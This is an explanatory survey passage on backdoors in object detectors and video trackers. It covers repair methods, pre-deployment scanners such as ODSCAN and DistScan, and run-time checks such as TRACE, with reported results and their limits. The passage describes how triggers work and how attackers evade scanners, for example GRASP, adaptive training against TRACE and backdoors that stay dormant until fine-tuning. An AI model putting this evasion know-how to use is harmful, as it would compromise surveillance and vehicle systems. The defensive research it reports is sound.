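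Unlearning trains the network to stop reacting to the trigger, so the defender needs examples of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) assumes that the defender has a small set of images with the real trigger. Fine-tuning on such images isolates the weight change responsible for the backdoor, which the defender can then remove. The owner of a surveillance system might have suitable footage if the system has recorded an attack. Otherwise the defender must first reconstruct the trigger, which *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) does for classifiers. In that study's comparison, fine-pruning still left an attack success rate of 32 percent or more.

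### Repairing a poisoned tracker

Li and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on clean data could remove an FSBA backdoor from a SiamFC++ tracker. They fine-tuned the tracker for 20 epochs (passes through the data), as many as in the original training, using clean samples from 5 or 10 percent of either the original training collections or GOT10K. Before fine-tuning, the tracker's precision on OTB100 was 84.0 on clean videos and 25.5 on videos with the trigger in the first frame, a gap of 58.5 points. After fine-tuning, the gap was still above 40 points in every case, a reduction of less than a third.

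The table gives precision for the other repairs. An unpoisoned SiamFC++ scored 84.4 on clean videos and 80.9 on triggered ones.

| Repair of the FSBA tracker | Clean videos | Triggered videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 25.5 |
| 5% of channels pruned | 51.0 | 26.7 |
| 20% of channels pruned | 50.4 | 29.0 |
| 30% of channels pruned | 43.3 | 21.7 |
| Mode connectivity repair, 5% clean data | 82.0 | 17.3 |
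| Mode connectivity repair, 10% clean data | 84.1 | 22.1 |

Removing the least active 5 percent of channels (groups of neurons) lowered the tracker's score by 33 points on clean videos and raised it by about one point on triggered ones. Li and colleagues describe no fine-tuning after the pruning. They also did not prune an unpoisoned SiamFC++, so the large drop may reflect how badly this tracker tolerates pruning more than where the backdoor is.

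Mode connectivity repair combined the backdoored tracker with a second backdoored tracker trained from a different random start. It used clean data to find a path between the two sets of weights and took the model halfway along it. This model still worked on clean videos, but the trigger did even more damage than before the repair.

Huang and colleagues poisoned a SiamRPN++ tracker with the clean-label version of BadTrack, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 5 percent of the clean training data. They tested it on the VOT2018 benchmark using expected average overlap (EAO), which combines the accuracy of the boxes with how often the tracker loses its target. Before fine-tuning, the trigger reduced the tracker's EAO from 0.368 to 0.075. After fine-tuning, the score on triggered video rose only to about 0.2.

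Fine-tuning made the backdoor much weaker, though the tracker was still unreliable. With the trigger present, the fine-tuned tracker scored 0.2, and even an unpoisoned SiamRPN++ scores only 0.334, because the chessboard covers part of the target. Measured against 0.334, fine-tuning repaired almost half of the damage. Huang and colleagues instead compare 0.2 with the much higher score on clean video, and conclude that BadTrack is robust to fine-tuning.

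Fine-tuning on all the clean training data for 20 epochs did not fully restore the tracker's score on video containing the trigger either, and it lowered the score on clean video, which Huang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The original training also took 20 epochs, so someone with that much trusted data could train a new tracker from scratch with about the same effort.

Pruning OSTrack meant removing attention heads, the units that relate image patches to one another, starting with the least important. On LaSOT, the score on triggered video rose slightly as the score on clean video fell, but it never came close to normal. Adding random noise to the video didn't help against either attack. It made both trackers worse on clean video, while FSBA's triggered precision stayed below 30 and BadTrack's triggered score fell further.

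Huang and colleagues also suggest mixing or regenerating the backgrounds of training images to remove BadTrack's triggers before training. They did not test this, and they caution that a tracker needs realistic backgrounds to learn from.

### A repair designed for detectors

In May 2026, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, the group behind BadDet+, published a stronger method in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. It is designed for a defender who has a backdoored detector and a few clean images, but doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's goal. The group knows of only one earlier repair method for detectors, which works only on Faster R-CNN and requires examples of the backdoor.

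The method creates substitutes for the trigger. It takes one object in a clean image and searches for a faint disturbance inside the object's box that makes the detector miss the object or name the wrong class. A backdoored network has a shortcut to one of these errors, so the search should tend to find disturbances that use it. The method then trains the detector to recognise the object despite the disturbance.

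Let $s_{\text{true}}$ be the detector's score for the correct class, $s_{\text{other}}$ its highest score for any wrong class, $s_{\max}$ the higher of the two, and $\tau$ the threshold for reporting a box. The search tries to reduce one of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{miss}} = \operatorname{sp}(s_{\max} - \tau), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{wrong}} = \operatorname{sp}(\tau - s_{\text{other}}),$$

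where $\operatorname{sp}(t) = \log(1 + e^t)$ grows steadily with $t$. It gives more weight to whichever error is easier to cause. (An extra term concentrates the wrong-class scores on a single class.) The repair step adds the opposite aims to the normal training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repair}} = \operatorname{sp}(\tau - s_{\text{true}}) + \operatorname{sp}(s_{\text{other}} - \tau).$$

The program applies this loss only to the predictions for the chosen object. Otherwise, the many predictions for the background and other objects would dilute its effect.

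The table gives median results for three detectors, FCOS, YOLOv5 and DINO, attacked with BadDet and BadDet+. The defender had 500 clean images for PASCAL VOC and 100 for the traffic signs. Accuracy kept is the clean mAP after repair as a percentage of the clean mAP before it, and can exceed 100 percent if the extra training helps. The success rate is calculated over attacked objects in single images.

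| Repair | VOC: accuracy kept | VOC: attack success | Signs: accuracy kept | Signs: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 98.1% | 94.5% | 105.3% | 72.2% |
| Pruning | 72.1% | 96.7% | 101.8% | 87.0% |
| Pruning and fine-tuning | 97.2% | 94.7% | 106.6% | 74.7% |
| FT-SAM | 99.5% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 65.3% |
| New method | 90.0% | 16.3% | 90.5% | 3.7% |

The new method thus lowers the detector's clean accuracy by about a tenth. It needs little data. The median attack success rate rose to 27 percent with only 125 images for VOC and to 11 percent with 25 for the signs, still far below the rates for the other methods with the full set. The published timings imply that 30 passes through 500 images take about one hour for YOLOv5 and two and a half hours for DINO on a fast graphics card.

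The repair worked less well against attacks that make objects disappear, which matters for tracking but doesn't show in the combined medians. After the repair, 37.9 percent of objects on VOC and 25.1 percent of the signs still disappeared, while attacks meant to make the detector name the wrong class succeeded 12.6 and 1.4 percent of the time. A simpler version of the search left only about 10 percent of the signs undetected, but a defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal can't tell which version to use.

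Even an incomplete repair could save many tracks. If a detector missed a person in 38 percent of frames, independently from frame to frame, it would almost never miss that person in 30 consecutive frames. But if it always missed the same 38 percent of people, associating detections across frames could not recover their tracks. Measurements on separate images can't distinguish these cases.

Dunnett and colleagues also tested repaired detectors on photographs of signs with real triggers. The results were similar to those on edited images, but the share of signs named correctly varied more. The method doesn't address backdoors that make a detector report nonexistent objects. It may also be less suitable for triggers outside the object's box, such as a mug on a table, because it places its disturbances inside the box.

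A developer could apply the method to the detector in a tracking-by-detection system, but this would leave a poisoned re-identification network unchanged. A single-object tracker would need a different search, such as one for disturbances that pull the box off the target. Dunnett and colleagues tested neither kind of tracker.

### What would be a fair test?

The tracker results come from the researchers who designed the attacks and wanted to show that they survive defences. They chose basic defences developed for classifiers and tried each on a single tracker per attack. A defence can fail because the backdoor is hard to remove or because the defence's settings are poor. In Dunnett and colleagues' tests, for instance, the repair worked best when the disturbance could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, and worse when the limit was much smaller or larger.

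Dunnett and colleagues had the opposite interest, as they were testing their own defence. Their experiments don't include an attacker who knows about the repair and trains the backdoor to withstand it. In a fair test, independent defenders would tune several repairs without knowing the trigger or the attacker's goal, and attackers would then get a chance to adapt.

Researchers should also apply the same repairs to an unpoisoned tracker as a control, to measure how much the repair itself reduces accuracy. Another useful comparison is with a new tracker trained only on the defender's trusted data, because a repair is worthwhile only if the repaired tracker is better than the new one.

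The test videos should include some with a filmed trigger in the first frame, as in FSBA's repair tests, and others where it appears only later, as in BadTrack's. For multi-object trackers, the tests should report how many tracks a repair saves as well as how many boxes are missed.

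## Can a backdoored model be recognised before it is used?

Repair takes computing time and usually lowers accuracy, so an owner would first want to know whether a model has a backdoor. Someone who has downloaded a finished model typically has the file and a few clean images, but no example of the trigger. The best-studied method here is trigger inversion, which searches for a small pattern that makes the model behave suspiciously. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later adapted it to object detectors.

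### The smallest pattern that changes every answer

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used method for detecting backdoors in classifiers, which treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Making an ordinary classifier label every picture as a cat would require changing a large part of each picture, but if the classifier has a backdoor leading to "cat", a change the size of the trigger is enough.

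The defender picks a class $t$ and searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which controls where and how strongly the pattern covers an image $x$:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p, \qquad \min_{m,\,p}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x'), t)\big] + \lambda \sum m.$$

The first term falls as the classifier $f$ assigns more of the altered images to class $t$. The second term keeps the mask small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The defender repeats the search for every class and compares the sizes of the resulting patterns. If nine classes need patterns of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 12, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

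TrojAI was a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA in which teams competed to identify backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the contests. They also note that it assumes a small, consistent trigger, and that it works poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary image content. An attacker who controls the training can also prepare for inversion, for example with GRASP, a technique that changes how the model responds to images near the triggered ones so that a search guided by gradients misses the trigger.

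### Why detectors and trackers are harder to search

A classifier gives one answer per image, while a detector gives a set of boxes, so a trigger might change an object's class, remove or move its box, or create a false one. The defender doesn't know which effect to look for, which object is affected, where to put the trigger or where a false box should appear.

An image 300 pixels square contains about two billion possible boxes. If the trigger and the false box can each occupy any of them, and there are 80 classes, a search faces more than $10^{20}$ combinations. The last steps of object detection, confidence filtering and non-maximum suppression, also make searching difficult. They either keep a box or delete it, which gives no guidance to a search that works by small improvements.

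Single-object trackers have no list of classes for a defender to go through. The attacker may not have chosen a particular output either, since FSBA only distorts the tracker's features and doesn't control where the box ends up. A search for the pattern that causes the largest tracking error would find one in any tracker, because covering part of the target always does some harm. With no other classes for comparison, the defender would need known clean trackers to judge whether the pattern is unusually small.

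### How ODSCAN narrows the search

*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) made the search on detectors manageable. It needs access to the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class. Several of the same researchers had already worked on the problem in *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), which gives more weight to the more vulnerable boxes.

ODSCAN works on the detector's raw boxes, before any filtering. SSD, one of the detectors tested, produces 8,732 raw boxes per image but reports only about eight on a typical COCO image. Almost anywhere an attacker might want a false box, there is already a raw box nearby classified as background. ODSCAN can therefore treat every effect as a change of class. A person disappears when their box changes from "person" to "background". A box seems to move when it changes to "background" and a neighbouring box changes from "background"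 to "person".

The scan then has four steps.

1. ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects in the clean images and records which wrong classes gain the most. Poisoning brings the affected class and the attacker's target class closer together, so even a wrong patch tends to raise the target's score a little. The five most suspicious pairs of classes go forward.
2. For each pair, it optimises a pattern placed on or beside the object. Most triggers in the TrojAI detectors work only near the object they affect, so there is no need to search the whole image. At first the search tries to change all the relevant boxes. It then weights each box by its current confidence in the target class, so that the boxes easiest to change dominate.
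3. It restricts the pattern to a shape with straight edges inside a small square, by default 6 percent of the image width. Some attackers train the backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, and an unrestricted search tends to produce scattered pixels that don't activate it.
4. It reports a backdoor if the pattern works on at least 60 percent of images and the detector's confidence in the false class is at least 0.8.

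The confidence rule reduces false alarms from weaknesses that occur naturally in clean models. In one clean detector, a patch covering part of a traffic sign changed the sign's predicted class in 60 percent of images.

ODSCAN's published rates correspond to catching 123 of 129 backdoored object detectors from the TrojAI contests and wrongly flagging 8 of 136 clean ones. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to object detectors caught 35 percent of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the clean ones. ODSCAN found 94 percent of the backdoors that make objects disappear and all 15 that move bounding boxes, the two effects most relevant to tracking. An ODSCAN scan took about seven minutes on average, compared with 50 hours for the adapted Neural Cleanse.

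Cheng and colleagues set their thresholds using training models supplied by the organisers, but the contest's final test used hidden models. In the harder of the two detector rounds, ODSCAN had an AUROC of 0.926, calculated over models instead of images, and the next-best team had 0.763.

About half of the models in these tests had backdoors, which is unlikely to be true of models on a public website. If one model in a hundred had a backdoor, only about one in seven of the models ODSCAN flagged would be backdoored, given its error rates. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model further or to choose another supplier.

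The final confidence rule may also be easier to evade than Cheng and colleagues suggest. They trained backdoors to produce false classes with low confidence, and ODSCAN still reconstructed patterns that worked on every image. But at the three lowest settings, the detector's confidence was only 0.50 to 0.73. The default rule requires 0.8, so it would have passed all three models as clean. Cheng and colleagues reach their more favourable conclusion by comparing these results with a clean model, whose confidence was 0.002.

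### Traces in the boxes that a detector discards

In August 2026, Wang, Zhao and colleagues proposed DistScan in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. The method counts how often each class occurs among a detector's raw predictions on clean images, without searching for a trigger.

Non-maximum suppression and the confidence filter discard nearly all of the network's raw guesses, so the final output shows little about how the weaker ones are distributed across classes. In a clean detector, each class's share of the raw guesses roughly matches its share of the training data. If an attacker relabels many objects as buses, the network is trained on more "bus" labels and becomes slightly more likely to guess "bus", even without the trigger. This shift may be too small to produce a false bus in the final output, but it can show up when thousands of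 weak guesses are added together.

Wang and colleagues found that, as expected, a target class became more common among the raw predictions when an attack turned other objects into it, and a class became less common when an attack made it disappear. The two versions of Detector Collapse, which flood the output with false boxes or blind the detector, changed the frequencies of many classes at once. Both versions leave the annotations unchanged, so these changes must come from the attacker's extra loss term.

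To scan a model, the defender runs it on clean images, ignores raw predictions with a score below 0.0005 and counts the rest by class. This gives a distribution $P$, which the defender compares with the class frequencies $Q$ of the training data using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c Q_c \log\frac{Q_c}{M_c}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

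The result is 0 if the distributions are the same. If two classes are equally common in training, a 60 to 40 split in the raw predictions gives about 0.005, and a 90 to 10 split gives about 0.10. The defender treats the model as backdoored if the result exceeds a threshold.

The table shows each method's main results. The two columns come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which method is better.

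| | ODSCAN | DistScan |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | SSD, Faster R-CNN, DETR | YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN |
| Backdoor effects | Wrong class, missing object, false object, moved box | All objects get the wrong class, all disappear, or false boxes fill the image |
| Backdoored models caught | 123 of 129 (95%) | 204 of 216 (94%) |
| False alarms | 8 of 136 clean models (6%) | None in 11 of 12 test settings, 1 of 18 clean models in the other |
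| Running time | About 7 minutes | Not given in the main evaluation |

DistScan should be fast because it runs the detector on only a small set of images. For Faster R-CNN, the set was 200 cropped objects from PASCAL VOC or 800 from COCO.

DistScan's error rates are probably too favourable, because Wang and colleagues set the threshold to whatever value gave the highest accuracy on the models being tested. They seem to have done this separately for each attack, since the same 18 clean YOLOv5 detectors produced a false alarm in one attack's test and none in the others. A defender doesn't know the attack, so can't tune the threshold this way. DistScan's AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.91 to 1.00 in the main tests. It averaged 0.87 in 18 further settings, which included more selective attacks and two more detectors.

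Accuracy on Faster R-CNN also depends heavily on the settings. On COCO, raising the cut-off for weak predictions from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the share of models judged correctly from 95 to 68 percent. Using whole images instead of cropped objects had a similar effect. All the backdoors in the main test were strong, because the researchers kept only models whose mAP fell below 0.05 when the trigger was present.

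Results conflict for an attack that gives every object in the image the same false class. Cheng and colleagues report that ODSCAN caught 29 of 30 such detectors without a false alarm, but when Wang and colleagues ran it against this attack, it caught none of 72. They attribute the failure to ODSCAN's assumption of a local trigger and a specific pair of classes, and describe it as limited to patches of one colour. That limit doesn't fit the original method, which optimises a full pattern and recovered a picture of a traffic sign in one test, although the researchers had supplied the target class. Differences in data and settings are a likelier explanation. The original test used artificial street scenes, while the later one used photographs, triggers of various sizes and ODSCAN's published settings.

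*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024) describes another scanner, which checks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes regions and the part that classifies them. It works only on detectors with both parts, such as Faster R-CNN. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it caught none of the detectors trained to flood the image with false boxes.

### When the trigger is a real object

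Most of these tests used small patches. A T-shirt can cover a large part of the image, and ODSCAN works worse when it has to search a larger area. With the default square, it caught 11 of 12 backdoored detectors. With a square 12 percent of the image width, it caught 5, and at 25 percent it caught 3. The triggers in this test were small, so the result doesn't show how well a large square would work for a large trigger. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger's size would have to try several sizes.

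ODSCAN caught 39 of 40 backdoored detectors whose trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a traffic light and a sign in the same scene. It did so by finding a patch that resembled one of the objects. These attacks changed the classes of detected objects or added false ones, and the trigger objects only had to appear together. In *CIS-BA*, the person must be in the right position under the umbrella. A patch cannot reproduce that arrangement, so the same search could work only if the network also reacts to the umbrella by itself.

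Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, tried to identify the physical object that triggers a backdoor. They started with ordinary inversion, which produced a smudge that no one could wear. A program then compared the smudge with photographs of 50 accessories, including hats, sunglasses and bow ties, and found the position and size at which each fitted best. It pasted each accessory onto clean faces and ranked the accessories by how often they changed the network's answer.

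The attacker's accessories were similar to those in the collection but not identical. Across 50 networks with one trigger each, the search using the smudge placed the right kind of accessory in the right colour among its top five 74 percent of the time. Trying every accessory at many positions and sizes did so 56 percent of the time. After the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, the figures fell to 68 and 38 percent, so the smudge is more useful when there are more candidates.

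The method is much less reliable at deciding whether a network has a backdoor. At the chosen threshold, it flagged five of the ten clean networks. Raj and colleagues attribute these alarms to accidental backdoors. Such weaknesses may be exploitable, but a buyer who rejected every flagged network would also reject half of the clean ones. The reported detection rate of 94 percent is also hard to interpret, because a test of ten backdoored networks can only give multiples of 10 percent if each network counts once.

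All the accessories were pasted in digitally, which is easier with faces because sunglasses always go over the eyes. A similar collection for street cameras would need images of bags, umbrellas and shirts from many angles. It would also have to include something close to the attacker's trigger, since a plain blue shirt might not reveal a backdoor that responds to a bear on a blue shirt.

### Backdoors that are not active yet

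A scan at download can miss a backdoor that becomes active only after the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (2026) demonstrated this with pretrained image classifiers adapted by prompt learning, which learns an addition to the input instead of retraining the whole network. After adaptation, the trigger succeeded close to 99 percent of the time on standard tests, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*. In one test before adaptation, it succeeded 0.10 percent of the time, the same as in a clean model. The backdoor scanner Neural Cleanse flagged none of the six backdoored models.

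The attacker needs a rough idea of the later task, and the attack depends on developers adapting the model with that one method. For many trackers, developers instead train the backbone further, which might remove such a backdoor or fail to activate it. Either way, developers should scan the finished tracker as well as the downloaded parts.

### What a scanner for a whole tracker would search over

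A developer can already scan the detector in a tracking-by-detection system with DistScan or ODSCAN, but the two methods cover different cases. Many pedestrian trackers use a detector with only one class. DistScan doesn't work on these detectors because every raw prediction counts as a pedestrian, so the divergence it measures is always zero. Scanning with ODSCAN becomes easier because a backdoor can only change a person to background or background to a person.

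Neither method is well suited to backdoors that resize boxes, because both check only for changes in class. A box that shrinks to 80 percent of its width and height keeps the same class. A scanner for trackers would also have to measure box coordinates over many frames, because a box that shrinks slowly can stay assigned to the same track.

The re-identification network needs a separate search, because its output is a vector and not a class. For a network $r$ and pictures $a$ and $b$ of different people, a scanner could look for a small pattern $t$ that makes everyone look alike:

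$$\min_t\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\,\big\lVert r(a \oplus t) - r(b \oplus t) \big\rVert,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the pattern to the picture. Two people who carry the same bag look more alike to a clean network too, so this search also needs a clean network for comparison.

A scanner for a single-object tracker must also search over time, because FSBA, BadTrack and TAT put their triggers in different frames or crops. If it tried only one arrangement, it could miss the other backdoors. Finding a TAT backdoor would require searching for two triggers together. Reese and colleagues describe a similar search, TIJO, which jointly reconstructs an image trigger and a text trigger in models that answer questions about pictures. TIJO raised AUROC from 0.6 to 0.92 for backdoors that need both triggers.

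Query-propagation trackers would take the longest to scan, because an error may appear many frames after the trigger. If every step of the search had to process 60 frames instead of one image, a seven-minute scan would take about seven hours, and the defender would have to repeat it for each possible effect and trigger timing. For any multi-object tracker, the scanner should then run the complete system with the pattern it has found, count lost tracks and identity switches, and compare the results with those from a clean tracker.

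The ODSCAN and DistScan experiments cover only object detectors. TrojAI's table of inversion results lists 17 rounds, on models ranging from image classifiers to language models. Two rounds were on object detectors and none were on trackers.

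## Can a trigger be caught while the tracker is running?

Scanning a model before use can miss a backdoor, and a customer who sends video to someone else's tracking service can't scan the model at all. In both cases, the user can still examine the video going into the tracker and the boxes coming out. Abbasi and colleagues caution that such run-time defences add delay and false alarms, and that some triggers can evade them.

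### Changing the colours

The simplest defence alters every frame slightly before the tracker receives it, to try to disrupt the trigger while keeping the target recognisable. Li and colleagues tested this on a SiamFC++ single-object tracker with an FSBA backdoor. They changed the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of OTB100 videos whose first frame contained the trigger. Precision was 25.5 without processing and stayed below 40 at every setting. An unpoisoned tracker scores 80.9 on the same triggered videos, so the colour changes recovered at most about a quarter of the precision lost to the backdoor.

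Huang and colleagues applied the same four changes to VOT2018 videos given to a SiamRPN++ tracker poisoned with clean-label BadTrack. None restored normal tracking. Stronger changes to hue and saturation worsened tracking both with and without the trigger.

The choice of trigger may explain part of this. FSBA's trigger was a black-and-white square, which has no hue or saturation, so the two treatments that adjust those properties change the rest of the frame but not the trigger. Changing the brightness also has little effect on it. In common image software, the strongest setting tested, 0.4, darkens a picture by up to 40 percent. White then falls from 255 to 153 while black stays at 0, so the edges of the square remain obvious.

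Neither attack optimised its trigger to withstand colour changes. An attacker who plans to use a printed trigger outdoors has to do this, because sun, shade and camera settings alter the pattern in much the same way as the defence does. A network trained to react to the trigger at many levels of brightness would probably still react to it after the defence is applied. A stronger colour change might work, but it could also prevent the tracker from recognising its target.

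In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) likewise judge input changes ineffective against patterns optimised over many random transformations. Their own pattern is adversarial and is printed on an umbrella to mislead drones that follow people. While optimising it, they randomly varied its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, the four properties that the defences change.

### Covering or repainting part of the picture

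A defender can also cover a suspicious region with a plain patch, or use an image generator to repaint it to match its surroundings. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* cites two established defences that block triggers, Februus and NEO, but lists NEO as unsuitable for object detectors.

Covering a trigger does little harm to tracking when the object is large in the frame, but a lot when it is small. With the camera from the earlier distance example, a pedestrian 10 metres away is about 290 pixels tall and 83 wide, and a chessboard of BadTrack's proportions on their chest is 23 pixels across. A 24-pixel square mask hides the chessboard and only 2 percent of the pedestrian's bounding box. At 50 metres, the same mask covers the pedestrian's whole width and 41 percent of their height. Repainting would do even more harm at that distance, because filling the region with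 pavement removes much of the person from the picture, which is the effect a disappearance attack aims for.

A mask that shrinks with the object would avoid this problem, but the defender would first have to find the object, and a disappearance backdoor removes its box. If the trigger is large, such as a blue T-shirt, covering it might switch off the backdoor and let the detector find the wearer by their head and legs, but the box could then be the wrong size. The umbrella trigger in *CIS-BA* has no pattern to cover, since the person and the umbrella are both ordinary objects.

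### Testing a frame against other backgrounds

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* presents TRACE, which checks for a trigger by making many altered copies of a frame and looking for unusual patterns in the object detector's output. It needs only the predicted boxes and confidence scores, so it works without access to the model's weights or training data.

One half of the method uses the fact that detectors rely partly on an object's surroundings. In an exploratory test, the researchers pasted a dog, a person and a trigger onto ten backgrounds. The backdoored detectors had learned to report the trigger as a person. Their confidence in the dog and the person varied with the background, while their confidence in the trigger stayed high on all ten.

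To use this on a whole frame $x$, TRACE blends it faintly with a series of unrelated background pictures $b_j$:

$$x_j = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,b_j .$$

In one illustration, the opacity $\alpha$ is 0.15. TRACE calculates the variance of each reported object's confidence across the blended copies and keeps the lowest variance in the frame, $V_{\text{context}}$. An unusually low $V_{\text{context}}$ suggests that a trigger is creating or relabelling an object.

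Some harmless objects are as stable as triggers. A stop sign has nearly the same shape and colour everywhere, so detectors recognise it in almost any setting. TRACE therefore compares each stable object with a reference picture of its class and ignores it if the two look similar enough.

This half can't detect a disappearance trigger, because a missing object has no confidence score to measure. For that case, TRACE pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the frame and records how confidently the detector recognises it. The confidence hardly changes across a clean frame, but it drops sharply near a disappearance trigger, which suppresses detections around it. When the sign covers the trigger, detection returns to normal and the missing objects may reappear. TRACE combines these changes in confidence with any newly appearing objects and calculates the variance over all positions,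 $V_{\text{focus}}$.

The final score is

$$S(x) = \sigma(V_{\text{focus}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{context}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. TRACE flags the frame if $S$ exceeds a threshold. A frame therefore looks suspicious if its objects are abnormally stable against new backgrounds, or if detections are abnormally unstable when the pasted sign moves.

The researchers tested TRACE on seven attacks with YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and DETR, using COCO, PASCAL VOC and artificial traffic-sign scenes. All the results are for detectors on still images. The table compares the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of TRACE and Detector Cleanse, the only earlier method of this kind designed for detectors, for YOLOv5 on COCO.

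| Attack | Effect of the trigger | TRACE | Detector Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A false object appears | 0.913 | 0.650 |
| Regional misclassification | A nearby object gets the wrong class | 0.932 | 0.590 |
| Global misclassification | All objects get the same wrong class | 0.924 | 0.608 |
| Object disappearance | Nearby objects of one class vanish | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Untargeted attack | Objects carrying the trigger vanish | 0.868 | 0.669 |
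| Clean-image attack | An object vanishes when ordinary objects occur together | 0.817 | 0.662 |
| Detector Collapse, blindness version | All objects vanish | 0.968 | 0.730 |

TRACE averages 0.90 for YOLOv5 on COCO, 0.85 for Faster R-CNN and 0.82 for DETR. It scores much higher than the older Detector Cleanse, but the researchers tested their own reconstruction of that method, whose code isn't public. They also chose poisoning rates that gave every attack a success rate above 90 percent, and a weaker backdoor might be harder to detect.

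The clean-image attack, which uses ordinary objects as the trigger, had the lowest score in the table. *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"* (2025) attributes this to the objects being both the trigger and normal parts of a scene. A T-shirt trigger could also be difficult to detect, because a small pasted sign can't cover all of it and make the wearer reappear.

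The researchers also considered an attacker who knows about TRACE and trains the backdoor to behave like a clean model under both tests. They conclude that the method holds up, because evading it makes the attack less reliable. But in one setting for object disappearance, the attack still succeeded 75 percent of the time while TRACE's AUROC fell to 0.58, little better than guessing. This attacker must control the training, so the result doesn't apply to someone who only poisons data.

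### Is that fast enough for live video?

TRACE's recommended settings add 80 detector runs per frame, 30 for backgrounds and 50 for images with pasted signs. It has no published running time in seconds, but in the *Detector Collapse* tests, YOLOv5 needed about 5 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card. At that speed, TRACE would take 0.4 seconds per frame, and keeping up with a camera recording 30 frames per second would require about twelve such cards. Processing several copies at once would reduce the time. The rival methods do not obviously need less computation, since one uses 75 altered copies of each image and another uses 100.

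A tracker can't wait for the result. At 2.5 frames per second, someone walking sideways at 1.4 metres per second moves 56 centimetres between frames, more than the width of their body. Xie and colleagues say that drones are also more likely to lose a target when the tracker runs slowly. They consider *Robust Tracking against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a defence for single-object trackers, impractical in real time because it repeatedly computes gradients to clean each frame.

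TRACE could instead run beside the tracker and check one frame in twelve. Disappearance triggers usually have to work for a second or more to end a track, so two or three checks would happen in that time. A trigger visible for only three frames would have a 75 percent chance of falling between checks.

False alarms add up quickly in video. If TRACE misjudged just 1 percent of clean frames, checking every frame would produce 1,080 false alarms an hour, and checking one in twelve would still produce 90. The owner also has to decide how the system should respond to an alarm. An image classification service can refuse a suspicious picture, but a tracker that discards suspicious frames creates the gap in detection that the attacker wants. Alerting an operator or switching to a different detector would be safer.

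Pedestrian trackers have a more basic problem, because their detectors may be trained only on the class "person" and so would not recognise the pasted stop sign. The defender would need a picture of a person that the detector finds reliably in any position, but people were among the objects whose detection confidence varied strongly with the background. Single-object trackers differ even more from the detectors TRACE was designed for, because they have no classes and report only one box. Nobody appears to have adapted TRACE to either kind of tracker.

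### Does the object move like what it is supposed to be?

A defence for video can use an object's motion, which is missing from a single image. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's class fits the way its box changes shape and position over time. If the backdoor in *CIS-BA* made a detector report a person under an umbrella as a stop sign, the box would still have a person's proportions and move like a pedestrian, so PercepGuard should flag it.

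Other systems compare different evidence. The table follows the classification by Xie and colleagues, who include VisionGuard, a 2024 defence for autonomous vehicles.

| System | Evidence it checks | Model it protects | Errors it was built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Shape and motion of the box | Detector | Wrong class |
| VOGUES | Position and movement of body parts | Multi-object tracker | Hidden objects, boxes pulled into or out of a vehicle's path |
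| PhySense | 3D shape, texture, behaviour, interaction with other objects | Detector or multi-object tracker | Wrong class |
| VisionGuard | The vehicle's own motion | Detector | Wrong class, hidden or false objects |

These four checks target adversarial attacks, such as printed or projected patterns, and none is known to have been tested on a backdoored tracker. In real-world experiments, PercepGuard detected 96 percent of displayed and projected adversarial patches on average. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that attackers trying to evade its system needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. Yu, Li and colleagues designed PhySense to detect and correct wrong classes, with real-time use in mind.

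The checks could apply to backdoors because they examine a model's output, whatever made it wrong. They would limit some attacks without stopping them. If a backdoor shrinks a pedestrian's box by 5 percent per frame, a person 10 metres away seems to retreat at about 15 metres per second, faster than any pedestrian can move. To make the motion look like walking at 1.4 metres per second, an attacker has to shrink the box much more slowly, taking about seven seconds to reach half its proper width.

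### When there is no box to check

If a person wears a disappearance trigger from the moment they enter the scene, the detector never reports them, so the tracker never starts a track. PercepGuard then has no class or sequence of boxes to compare, and the output looks the same as it would if the person were absent.

If the trigger appears after tracking has begun, the track stops partway. A program could flag people who vanish in the middle of the picture, far from any exit. But people also vanish behind vans and pillars, and detectors sometimes miss a clearly visible person for many frames without any attack. The program would have to wait long enough to rule out these ordinary gaps, and by then the tracker may have deleted the track.

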